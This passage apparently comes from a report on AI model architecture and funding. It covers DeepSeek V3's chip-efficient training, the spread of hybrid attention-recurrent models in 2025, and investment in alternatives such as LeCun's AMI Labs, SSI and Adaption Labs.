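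DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released that December, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model sent each token to experts on at most four machines to reduce traffic over the slow connections. Engineers scheduled the remaining communication to overlap with calculation, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

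This fits Hicks's theory closely, since DeepSeek worked hardest to save what the export rules had made scarce. It is much weaker evidence that scarcity turns research toward new paradigms, because V3 is still a transformer with a mixture of experts. Google researchers had used that combination since 2020 without any shortage of chips.

### The spread of hybrids in open models

Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers change the architecture more, and several developers of open models released them in 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron-H replaced most attention layers with Mamba-2, a recurrent design. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear both use three recurrent layers for every attention layer, the same ratio as Olmo Hybrid.

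The main benefit is that the model is cheaper to run on long texts. Because a recurrent layer's memory doesn't grow with the text, replacing three quarters of the attention layers can save up to 75 percent of the memory that attention needs. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear generated text up to six times as fast as a comparable model with full attention at a length of a million tokens. In training, it was only about 1.16 times as efficient. Reasoning models and agents produce very long texts, so developers had a growing reason to cut the cost of running them.

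Not all developers that adopted hybrid designs have kept them. The Chinese company MiniMax used one for MiniMax-01 in January 2025 but returned to full attention for M2 that October. Its team said the earlier design had looked fine on standard benchmarks but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for such designs was less mature. Both problems are among the difficulties of switching described above.

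All of these models still learn by predicting the next token, and all the hybrids keep some attention layers. They are best understood as attempts to make transformers more efficient, though the recurrent layers also add abilities that a pure transformer lacks.

### Money for other approaches

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. It builds on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, in which a network turns part of a video into an abstract summary and uses it to predict the summary of a missing part. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, that the network would have to try to predict if it worked pixel by pixel.

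The best-known demonstration, V-JEPA 2, predates the company. LeCun's group at Meta trained it in 2025 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. Its network is still a transformer, so it differs from the usual approach in what it learns to predict.

SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025 and had been seeking more at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever told Patel that the company had made good progress, but he declined to describe its ideas, so outsiders can't tell whether it is replacing the transformer or training one differently. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that Hooker's company, Adaption Labs, is trying to build AI systems that use less computing power. That goal is much closer to what Hicks would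 predict.

Together, these three companies raised about $4.1 billion, less than a tenth of the debt that Epoch AI traced to data centres and chips for Anthropic alone. Large companies also fund unconventional research that outsiders never see, so the true share going to such research is higher. Investors funded the three companies while spending on compute was still growing rapidly, which suggests that they were betting on a better method and not yet reacting to an economic limit.
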